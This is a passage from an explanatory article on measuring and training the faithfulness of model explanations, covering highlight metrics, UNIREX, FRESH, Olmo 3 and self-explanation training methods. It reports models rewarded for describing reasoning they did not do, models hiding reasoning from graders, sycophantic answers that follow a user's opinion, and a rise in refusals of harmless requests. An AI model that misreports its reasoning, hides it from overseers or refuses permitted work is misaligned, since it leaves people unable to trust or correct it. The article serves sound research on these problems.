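Comprehensiveness misses evidence when other words in the review support the same prediction. The classifier may well have used "terrible", but removing it barely changes the prediction because "awful" is still there. A highlight can also get an excellent sufficiency score while leaving out evidence the classifier used. If the classifier had relied on a director's name elsewhere in the review, "terrible" alone could still be enough for the same prediction.

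Both scores also depend on the model's predictions for incomplete text, which it may process differently from a normal review. Highlighting every word would give perfect sufficiency, so researchers usually highlight fixed shares of the text, from 1% to 50%, and average the results.

### Training for accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility together

Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, turned these scores into training objectives. One part of their system, the task model, predicts the label, and another part, the extractor, chooses the highlights. The full loss is

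$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha_c L_{\text{comp}} + \alpha_s L_{\text{suff}} + \alpha_p L_{\text{plaus}}.$$

The task loss rewards correct labels, and the plausibility loss rewards highlights that match human ones. The comprehensiveness loss falls when the task model does worse without the highlighted words, up to a set margin. The sufficiency loss falls when the task model does well with only those words. The weights $\alpha$ control how much each loss counts.

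Gradients can't pass through the selection of the top-scoring words, because each word is either selected or not. So when the task model and the extractor are separate networks, the faithfulness losses change only the task model, and the plausibility loss changes only the extractor. The extractor learns to highlight what people highlight, and the task model learns to behave as if those highlights were its reasons. In a second design, the two networks share most of their parameters, so every loss affects both.

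The table gives results on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of short passages from film reviews. The first row is for an ordinary classifier explained with integrated gradients, an attribution method.

| Source of highlights | Trained to match people | Trained for faithfulness | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | No | No | 0.119 | 0.258 | 93.8% |
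| Separate extractor | Yes | No | 0.142 | 0.255 | 94.9% |
| Separate extractor | Yes | Yes | 0.319 | 0.167 | 93.8% |
| Shared parameters | Yes | Yes | 0.302 | 0.113 | 93.7% |

The second row is the closest test of the original worry. The extractor was trained on human highlights, which had no effect on the task model, so only the explanations could change. These explanations scored much worse for faithfulness than those in the last two rows, but no worse than integrated gradients. Imitating human highlights did not reduce faithfulness here, perhaps because an ordinary sentiment classifier already relies on many of the words that people notice.

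Adding the faithfulness losses more than doubled comprehensiveness without a clear loss of accuracy. The highlights still closely matched human ones, scoring 85.8 out of 100 for the separate extractor and 82.6 for the shared design. By these measures, a system can be accurate, plausible and faithful at once.

It is less clear that the task model's reasoning changed as intended. Chan and colleagues also trained task models to fit highlights unrelated to the models' own computation. Comprehensiveness was 0.171 with random highlights, higher than for integrated gradients on the ordinary classifier. It was 0.242 with highlights that reversed the human choices, about the same as the 0.232 with the human choices. Sufficiency did differ, at 0.357 for the reversed highlights and 0.249 for the human ones.

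One possible reason is that the comprehensiveness loss teaches a model to lose confidence whenever words are missing. This would resemble the component that Hsia and colleagues built to raise the score artificially. They argue that a score is a useful benchmark only if optimizing it necessarily produces the improvement researchers want, and they conclude that current scores for highlights fail this requirement. The objection is stronger when the score is used as a training loss.

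Chan and colleagues found that the gains carried over to tasks outside the training data, which they take as evidence that faithfulness generalises. A system trained on film reviews still had higher comprehensiveness than sufficiency on hate speech, offensive language and irony, although it performed poorly on those tasks. On the hate speech data, for example, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 10 out of 100. A general tendency to lose confidence when words are missing could also carry over, so this test doesn't rule out the less favourable interpretation.

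### Pipelines that are faithful by construction

FRESH, a pipeline by Jain and colleagues, avoids the choice between these interpretations because its classifier receives only the extracted snippet. They first train another model on full documents and use an attribution method to score how important each word is to that model. An extractor then uses the scores to pick the snippet. The scores needn't be faithful to the first model, because the snippet is meant to explain only the classifier's predictions.

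Training the extractor on human highlights cannot break this guarantee, because the classifier still has to work with whatever snippets the extractor selects, even if they become more human-like. When Jain and colleagues added human highlights to the extractor's training, predictions improved slightly on biomedical abstracts, with no clear difference on a reading comprehension task.

Hiding text usually lowers accuracy somewhat. For each dataset, the table compares the average F1 score of a classifier that reads the full text with that of the best version of FRESH.

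| Task | Share of text kept | Full text | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Biomedical abstracts | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Long film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Reading comprehension | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 |

People could also use the snippets. They identified the sentiment of a long film review correctly 92% of the time from one continuous snippet, compared with 84% from a random snippet of the same length and 99% from the words human annotators had chosen. On reading comprehension, the figures were 69%, 65% and 87%. The small advantage over random snippets suggests that these explanations helped people more because they were readable than because they were well chosen.

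Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only which text the classifier used. It doesn't cover why the extractor chose that snippet or how the classifier used it. The snippet could even be a code, like the full stop in the restaurant reviews.

A snippet can be faithful in this sense, resemble a human highlight and still mislead people. Chan and colleagues trained a different pipeline, A2R, to match human highlights, and it matched them well. But when five annotators saw 50 reviews with A2R's highlights and predicted which of two labels the pipeline had chosen, they were right only 41.2% of the time, compared with 83.6% for highlights from UNIREX's separate extractor. A2R often predicted the wrong label while highlighting words that supported the right one. Annotators were still slightly more confident with its highlights than with those of any other system in the study.

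Those figures come from only a few people, who often disagreed. They still show that scoring highlights by how closely they resemble human ones can reward an explanation that contradicts the system's own answer, which is the same weakness Hase and colleagues found in BLEU.

### What plausibility costs in accuracy

If a model has to rely on the words that people choose, it may lose useful evidence that people ignore. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, measured this cost. They did not train highlights at all. Instead, they added a loss that rewards a classifier for giving the correct class a higher score when it reads only the human-highlighted words than when it reads random words from the same text. The total loss is

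$$L = w_1 L_{\text{label}} + w_2 L_{\text{rationale}}, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1.$$

They trained a series of classifiers with different weights and looked for those that no other classifier beat on both losses. They then generated highlights with the attribution method LIME and compared them with human highlights.

Each cell below compares a selected classifier with one trained on labels alone. The first number is the change in accuracy and the second is the change in the match with human highlights, both in percentage points. DistilBERT and BERT-Mini are small language models, and the last column shows a simpler classifier based on word frequencies.

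| Dataset | DistilBERT | BERT-Mini | Word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | −0.80, +1.11 | −0.84, +2.46 | −9.35, +6.96 |
| Film reviews | −0.28, +0.50 | +0.28, +0.39 | +0.56, +0.85 |
| Tweets | +0.09, +1.32 | +0.37, +0.64 | +0.24, +0.40 |

In five of the nine cases, accuracy and plausibility both improved. The largest gain in plausibility came with by far the largest loss of accuracy. Resck and colleagues picked these classifiers by hand after seeing test results, so the table probably makes the trade-off look milder than it would be on new data. Most of the gains are also small. For DistilBERT on hate speech, about half of the best-explained examples already had a perfect match, and the average gain on the remaining examples was 3.3 points.

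Of the two measures of faithfulness, sufficiency usually improved, by as much as 0.40, while comprehensiveness usually got slightly worse, by at most 0.10. Part of the improvement in sufficiency would be expected from any classifier trained on short excerpts, since the test also gives it short excerpts.

Resck and colleagues report that Jacovi and Goldberg objected on ethical grounds in 2021 to pursuing plausibility at all, because an explainer designed to convince people may give them unfaithful justifications. Resck and colleagues reply that they never train the explainer, LIME, so if its highlights look more human, the classifier's decisions must have changed. This is a good reason to train the classifier and leave the explainer alone, but the argument assumes that LIME describes the classifier faithfully, as they acknowledge. They also trained only the final layer of each language model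 in these experiments, which limits how far the model's reasoning could change.

### Olmo 3 before and after post-training

When a language model explains its own answers, the same parameters produce the answer and the explanation, so training on human preferences can change both. If such training generally made explanations less faithful, measurements of faithfulness during training should show a decline.

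Mayne and colleagues looked for one in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released checkpoints from successive stages of training. They measured normalized simulatability gain (NSG), the share of the possible improvement in predicting a model's answers that its explanations deliver. After pretraining, the models went through three further stages, known together as post-training:

- supervised fine-tuning on example responses
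- direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely
- reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding

The models come in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and each size has one version that reasons at length before answering and one that doesn't. Mayne and colleagues found that NSG was flat or falling from the end of pretraining to the finished base model, then rose through post-training for both versions at both sizes. The larger reasoning model reached its highest value, 34.3%, at its last checkpoint. The exception was that NSG dropped after developers fine-tuned the non-reasoning models to imitate an additional set of example responses, a step that didn't use preferences.

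This is evidence against a general decline, because post-training included a preference stage and the finished models' explanations were still more useful than the base models' for predicting their answers. Mayne and colleagues say that other model families would have to show the same pattern before anyone could attribute it to the training stages rather than something specific to Olmo 3.

There are other reasons for caution. DPO's effect is hard to separate from that of the other stages, because they came one after another and no comparison model skipped DPO. Post-training also makes models better at following instructions, so a base model may write unhelpful explanations simply because it hasn't learned to answer such requests. Preference pairs compare whole responses, which is different from rewarding an explanation for resembling a human one.

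NSG measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answers, and explanations from other model families had about nine-tenths the NSG of the model's own. NSG could therefore rise because a model's answers and explanations both became more conventional, even if the model described its own computation no better. For the Qwen 3 models, explanations written for the user had higher NSG than the raw chains of thought, which were more than five times as long. This may be because text written for a reader identifies the important factors more clearly, or only because the observer finds it easier to use.

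An average can also hide a decline on sensitive subjects such as moral dilemmas, where Mayne and colleagues found the lowest NSG. In a further test on social stereotypes, NSG was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for each in the main study. The comparison is rough because they created the follow-up questions differently in that test.

### Rewards that depend on the text

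*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found a decline of this limited kind in a related task, summarization, where "faithful" means true to the source document, not to the model's reasoning. The researchers took a fixed set of summaries from a model's final checkpoint and measured how strongly earlier checkpoints preferred the faithful ones. On safety-related material, DPO shifted the preference towards unfaithful summaries, and the shift persisted through later reinforcement learning. On general-capability or subjective material, DPO caused little decline, and the final model preferred faithful summaries more than the base model had. Preference training may therefore affect faithfulness differently across subjects, although a model that distorts a document won't necessarily misdescribe its own reasoning.

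Training on correct answers alone seems to have little effect on the faithfulness of self-explanations. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), models trained on gold labels often improved by less than 0.01 on the study's faithfulness scores, and some got worse. Better task performance alone therefore doesn't explain a large rise in faithfulness, at least on those measures.

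Neither these experiments nor the Olmo 3 analysis isolates the effect of rewarding explanations that people like. A direct test would start with two copies of one model, reward only one for such explanations, and compare how well each copy's explanations describe its behaviour. The reason to expect this reward to make explanations less faithful is still mostly theoretical. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) points out that human judges and reward models evaluate only the generated text, so they can't detect whether an explanation fits the process that produced the answer. A model could therefore get the same reward for describing good reasoning it didn't do as for reasoning well.

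OpenAI said in September 2026 that it keeps chains of thought from automated graders during reinforcement learning. The concern is that if graders could see a model's reasoning, the model could learn to write reasoning they approve of and hide the rest. Withholding the chain of thought removes that incentive, but it doesn't reward the model for describing its reasoning accurately.

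## Can a model be trained to explain its own behaviour?

Developers can observe what a model does and reward explanations that match it, instead of rewarding explanations that people would write or approve of. Suppose a model answers the hamburger question with "have fun" but switches to "tasty" when the words "with friends" are removed. Developers would then reward an explanation that mentions the friends, but not one that mentions only the hamburger, however sensible it sounds.

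Annotators can't supply the targets for this kind of training because the targets depend on the model. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) built a separate dataset for each model because a word that changes one model's answer may not affect another's.

### A game between a model and its simulator

Hase and colleagues made an early attempt in 2020, in the paper that introduced LAS. They trained two T5 models together. The task model answered questions and explained its answers, and the simulator tried to predict those answers. With $p_\phi$ for the simulator's probabilities, the reward for an explanation was

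$$r = \alpha\, p_\phi(\hat{y} \mid x, \hat{e}) - (1 - \alpha)\, p_\phi(\hat{y} \mid \hat{e}).$$

The first term rewards an explanation that helps the simulator predict the output when it also has the input. The second penalises an explanation that reveals the output on its own. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5. "The answer is exhaustion" makes the simulator almost certain of the output with or without the input, so its reward is about zero. An explanation that leads the simulator to give the output a probability of 0.9 with the input and 0.4 without it gets a reward of 0.25.

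This reward affected only the explanations, not the answers. The task model also kept training on gold labels and human explanations, so its loss still included the older target.

The researchers optimized the reward in two ways. With an approximate gradient method, leakage on CoS-E fell from 85.58% to 75.21% for the one-model rationalizing design. Its LAS rose from −1.31 to 3.08, but the confidence intervals overlap. Of the four changes in LAS across two designs and two datasets, only one was statistically significant, a rise from −15.83 to −10.08 for the one-model reasoning design on e-SNLI, which left the score well below zero. The other method, reinforcement learning, was unstable and lowered the rationalizing design's LAS on CoS-E to −9.15.

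The penalty also applies to good arguments, since they too make their conclusions predictable. Two models trained together may also come to rely on cues that mean little to anyone else. Hase and colleagues warn that their game could widen the gap between what helps T5 and what helps a person.

### Counterfactual Simulation Training

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) have the simulator predict the model's answer to a different question. Their method has five steps, and they repeat the last four for up to six rounds.

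1. They create pairs of questions. In the cue version, the original question contains a cue, such as the user's opinion, and the counterfactual question is the same without it. In the general version, a language model writes a related question, for example by changing "most" to "least". The researchers keep those on which the simulator and the tested model disagree about the right answer.
2. The tested model answers both questions. It writes one chain of thought for each cued question and 16 for each question in the general version.
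3. The simulator, another language model, reads the original question, the chain of thought and the answer, then predicts the answer to the counterfactual question. If it is right, the chain counts as faithful. It also makes a prediction without the chain.
4. An untrained copy of the tested model rewrites the unfaithful chains. In the cue version, it adds an explicit statement that the cue had an influence. The researchers keep a rewrite only if it leads the simulator to the right prediction, and give up after ten attempts.
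5. The model trains on the faithful and unfaithful chains.

With $r^+$ and $y^+$ for a faithful chain and its answer, and $r^-$ and $y^-$ for an unfaithful pair, the loss is

$$L = -R \log p(r^+, y^+ \mid x) - \lambda R \log\left(1 - p(r^-, y^- \mid x) + \epsilon\right).$$

The first term falls as the faithful chain becomes more likely, and the second falls as the unfaithful one becomes less likely. Hase and Potts set $\lambda$ to 0.4. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the logarithm finite. The weight $R$ is 5 when the chain turned a wrong prediction into a right one or vice versa.

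The simulator has the original answer both times, as in Mayne and colleagues' test, so a chain that only restates that answer can't improve the prediction.

In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the last donut, which her husband was saving, and adds that she thinks the answer is no. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b also answers no, but it answers yes when her opinion is left out of the prompt. Before training, its chain of thought mentioned her opinion but justified the answer on the grounds that the act was minor. After training, its chain of thought contained an argument that the act was wrong, followed by "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

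Every question has two choices, so this sentence gives away the answer to the counterfactual question. But it is also a claim about what the model does on other inputs, and if the claim is false, the simulator will make a wrong prediction, a risk that the leaks in e-SNLI and CoS-E don't carry.

### Large gains on cues and small ones elsewhere

For cued questions, the simulator in effect has to detect whether the cue changed the model's answer. Hase and Potts score this with the G-mean:

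$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}.$$

Recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator detects, and specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly identifies as not cue-driven. A model will have low recall if it never mentions cues and low specificity if it always attributes its answers to them.

Training raised gpt-oss-120b's G-mean by about 35 points on MMLU and by 31 to 48 points on four other datasets. On SNLI, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with a false-alarm rate below 3%. The score without the chain of thought barely changed, so the improvement came from the chains. Describing the test in the prompt raised Qwen3-235B's G-mean by only 11 points, compared with about 36 for training.

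On general counterfactuals, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and not all of that came from better explanations. The benefit of giving the simulator the chain grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3.0 on a set of questions about justice. On two other datasets, the simulator improved just as much without the chain, which means the model's answers had become easier to predict. There was no gain on MMLU.

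The model may not know what it needs to explain. In a separate experiment, Hase and Potts put the cue only in the counterfactual question, so the model had to describe in advance how an unseen cue would affect it. The model guessed which cue to discuss. General counterfactuals can change almost anything about a question, so they are at least as hard to anticipate.

The method also failed on cues that argue against an answer, such as a fake code comment that marks one choice as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% on persuading cues, but only from 53% to 57% on dissuading ones. The model had trained on the same dissuading cues and fitted the training data perfectly, but it did not generalize to new questions. Hase and Potts suggest that this is related to language models' known trouble with negation.

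A large weight $R$ on helpful chains of thought also rewards the model for following cues, because a chain helps the simulator most when a cue has changed the answer. A weight of 5 kept the rate of cue-following roughly constant in large models, but a higher weight could raise it. Any reward for agreement between explanation and behaviour can affect behaviour in this way, because a model can reach agreement by changing its behaviour instead of its explanation.

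### Mentioning a word only when it mattered

Cheah and colleagues use a simpler reward that needs no simulator. They insert text into a question and compare the model's answers with and without it. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says Jordan wants to be helpful. If Jordan "secretly" stays late, the model might say Jordan wants to take the credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer should then mention the secrecy.

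Let $I$ be 1 if the insertion changed the answer and 0 otherwise, and let $M$ be 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 otherwise. The reward is 1 when $I$ and $M$ are equal and 0 when they differ. Cheah and colleagues measure the result with Phi-CCT, the correlation between $I$ and $M$ over a whole dataset. If an insertion changes the answer to 50 of 100 questions, and the model mentions it in 40 of those cases and in 10 of the others, Phi-CCT is 0.6. A model that always or never mentions insertions gets no credit.

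With single-word insertions, reinforcement learning raised Phi-CCT from near zero to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3 8B. With hints such as a teacher's opinion, the reported scores were 0.664 and 0.607, and the highest score on datasets left out of training was 0.691. These three scores are less certain because the paper gives the same figures for a different experiment.

In that experiment, the models learned only to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. They became fairly good at this, but they still failed to mention the insertions that mattered in their written explanations.

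Cheah and colleagues detected mentions by searching for forms of the inserted word. This search misses paraphrases and would presumably count a sentence that names the word only to dismiss it. They also computed the influence labels only once, from the model before training, so the labels would be out of date if training changed the model's decisions. They acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the model's decisions shifting towards the labels.

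### Training on the most influential word

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* also uses labels from the original model, the older language model Tulu 2. The researchers hid each word of a text in turn and measured how far the model's confidence in its answer fell, as comprehensiveness does for a whole highlight. In "I hate waking up early", the word with the largest effect might be "hate". They trained the model to report this word in one of three formats, then tested whether the edit implied by each new explanation changed the model's answer. They call the training examples "pseudo-faithful" because hiding one word at a time only approximates what the model relied on. The table gives the share of explanations that passed when the 13-billion-parameter model judged the sentiment of tweets.

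| Format | Before training | After training | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0% | 25.5% | 30.4% |
| Blank the word out | 11.0% | 20.4% | 30.4% |
| Replace it to reverse the answer | 30.3% | 59.5% | 43.5% |

Most of the training examples failed the test, since removing one word often doesn't change the answer. The scores after training are therefore better than they look, although on SNLI the same model got slightly worse in two of the three formats.

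Training in one format often improved the others. A model trained to name influential words also got better at blanking them out and replacing them. Only naming words transferred reliably to new tasks, with training on tweets raising the score by 7.2 points on SNLI and 4.4 points on news topics.

The researchers considered whether the model had only learned a trick that suits the test. The model named emotional words and negations for tweets but words such as "Iraq" and "Google" for news, which they took as a sign of a more general ability. This evidence is weak, because a model could choose such words just by knowing what each task is about.

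### Explanations that keep up with the model

Outdated labels may do less harm than one would expect. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if a cue were missing. The correct replies came from the model's behaviour before training, and the researchers never updated them. They also penalised the model for departing from its original behaviour. With $p_0$ for the original model's probabilities and $p$ for the current model's, the loss is

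$$L = L_{\text{explanation}} + \lambda\, \text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p),$$

where KL measures how far the second set of probabilities has moved from the first.

The model's behaviour still drifted a little, so on some questions the old labels no longer described it. For example, the original model might choose A with a hint and B without it, while the trained model chooses B both times. Asked what it would answer if the hint were removed, a model that had only learned the labels would reply that its answer would change to B, while one that describes itself accurately would reply that its answer would stay the same.

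In such cases, the trained model's replies matched its current behaviour 79% of the time for hints on MMLU questions, 82% for moral judgements of Reddit posts, and 63% for decisions to refuse a request, even though Guo and colleagues had never trained the model on a description of its new behaviour. They call this introspective coupling.

Without the penalty, the effect disappeared, the model's behaviour drifted much further, and its replies described the original model better than the current one. Guo and colleagues also tested how accurate the labels have to be by regenerating them throughout training so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour and the rest were random errors. Coupling appeared when at least 70% matched. At 60% or less, the replies described neither the original nor the current model well.

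Another of their results is hard to reconcile with a fixed threshold. They trained Qwen on labels from Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with Qwen's own labels on only 53% of examples. Qwen's replies still matched its own behaviour better than they matched Llama's, although their accuracy was 69%, compared with 88% for a model trained on Qwen's labels. Random errors in the labels may reduce accuracy more than labels that consistently reflect another model's behaviour. An experiment with different learning rates also produced evidence against the threshold, and Guo and colleagues describe their account as incomplete.

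The labels must also vary. If a model refuses nearly every harmful request regardless of the user's stated role, the correct reply is almost always "would not change", and the model can learn to always give that answer without examining anything.

### Changing the behaviour to fit the explanation

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) distinguish two methods for making a model's statements about itself match its behaviour. Explanation training changes the statements, while behaviour training changes the behaviour.

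They first tested explanation training on a task where the correct explanation is known. A language model learned to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. For 50 coins, it also learned to state that probability. For 40 of the others, it then earned a reward for stating a probability that fitted its own flips. If it states $b$ and produces $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the reward is

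$$h \log b + t \log(1 - b).$$

With seven heads and three tails, the reward is −6.1 for stating 0.7 and −6.9 for stating 0.5. It is highest when the stated probability equals the share of heads.

For the last ten coins, which were not used in this step, the fit between the model's statements and its own flips rose from an $R^2$ of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. A model trained directly on the true probabilities of the other 90 coins reached 0.62, so rewarding the model for matching its statements to its flips worked about as well.

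In the second test, Llama 3.1 8B wrote short rules describing how it handles particular kinds of request, such as requests for hate speech. A panel of language-model judges scored whether its responses followed its rules. The judges applied different ethical theories, so they would tend to disagree about a vague rule. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then used each rule to predict whether Llama would refuse 400 borderline requests, which gives the normalized simulatability gain (NSG). It also wrote new requests that Llama should refuse according to each rule.

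| Training | NSG | Refused when its rule implied refusal | Successful attacks on HarmBench, a safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −9% | 36% | 15.0% |
| Explanations only | 81% | 92% | under 15% |
| Behaviour only | −29% | 62% | 0.5% |
| Both | 66% | 91% | 3.5% |

Explanation training made the model's rules far more useful for predicting refusals. Behaviour training made the model safer but left its rules vague, so they still didn't help Gemini predict refusals. It also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 1% to 10%.

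Pres and colleagues found that a model rewarded only for consistency tends to state rules that almost any behaviour can satisfy. It often claimed to follow the principle "be safe" in every situation. To prevent this, they had to ask for specific conditions and add other rewards. The method also needs both requests where a rule applies and requests where it doesn't. Qwen3-8B rarely refused anything, so a specific rule about refusals had no advantage over a vague one on its data.

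### Self-knowledge or a new style of report?

A sceptic could say that these models have learned only to write reports that pass the test. In Counterfactual Simulation Training, the rewritten chains all state that a cue had an influence, so a model could learn to add such a sentence whenever a prompt contains something that looks like a cue. The G-mean and Phi-CCT scores rule out the crudest version of this habit, because both penalise a model for claiming that a cue had an influence when it made no difference. But a model could learn which cues tend to change answers on which kinds of question, and its reports would then often be right without drawing on its own decision.

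Transfer results help to separate these possibilities.

| Training | Improved | Little or no improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual simulation, with cues | New cues; science, moral and medical questions | General counterfactuals |
| Reward for mentioning insertions | New datasets | Mostly none between single words and hints |
| Naming the most influential word | New tasks; longer lists of words; other formats | |
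| Self-CTRL, explanations only | New coins; new kinds of request | |

After Counterfactual Simulation Training, gpt-oss-120b reached a G-mean of 81% on six kinds of cue that it had not trained on. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, trained on MMLU, improved from 25% to 72% on medical exam questions. Neither model can have relied on memorised wording or subject matter. But every test put a conspicuous attempt at persuasion in the prompt, and the skill didn't carry over to general counterfactuals, as a sceptic would predict. Cheah and colleagues found slight transfer from inserted words to hints in Llama, with a Phi-CCT of 0.178, but none from hints to inserted words and none in Qwen.

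Guo and colleagues report results that are harder for the sceptic to explain. They invented nonsense multiple-choice questions and taught a model answers to them, while training it to explain only its answers to real questions. The model then correctly described how a hint affected its answers to 90.5% of the nonsense questions. A model with the same explanation training but no nonsense questions described this behaviour no better than chance, so general knowledge of how hints work was not enough.

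They also trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the first model's behaviour and on correct descriptions of it. The copy described the first model with 78.5% accuracy, which was lower than the first model's accuracy in describing itself. They then transferred pieces of the first model's internal activity from one prompt to another. Changes that shifted its answer also shifted its description of that answer, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty.

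The simplest interpretation is that the model works out what it would answer without the hint, using much of the computation that produces its answers, and reports the result. Such reports give information about the model, and this interpretation would explain why they still match the behaviour after it changes. But they are narrower than explanations in the usual sense. "The answer would change to B" shows that the hint mattered, but not how the model got from the hint to its answer. The reply also covers only the cue named in the question, so a model could describe a hint's effect perfectly and still rely on something nobody asked about.
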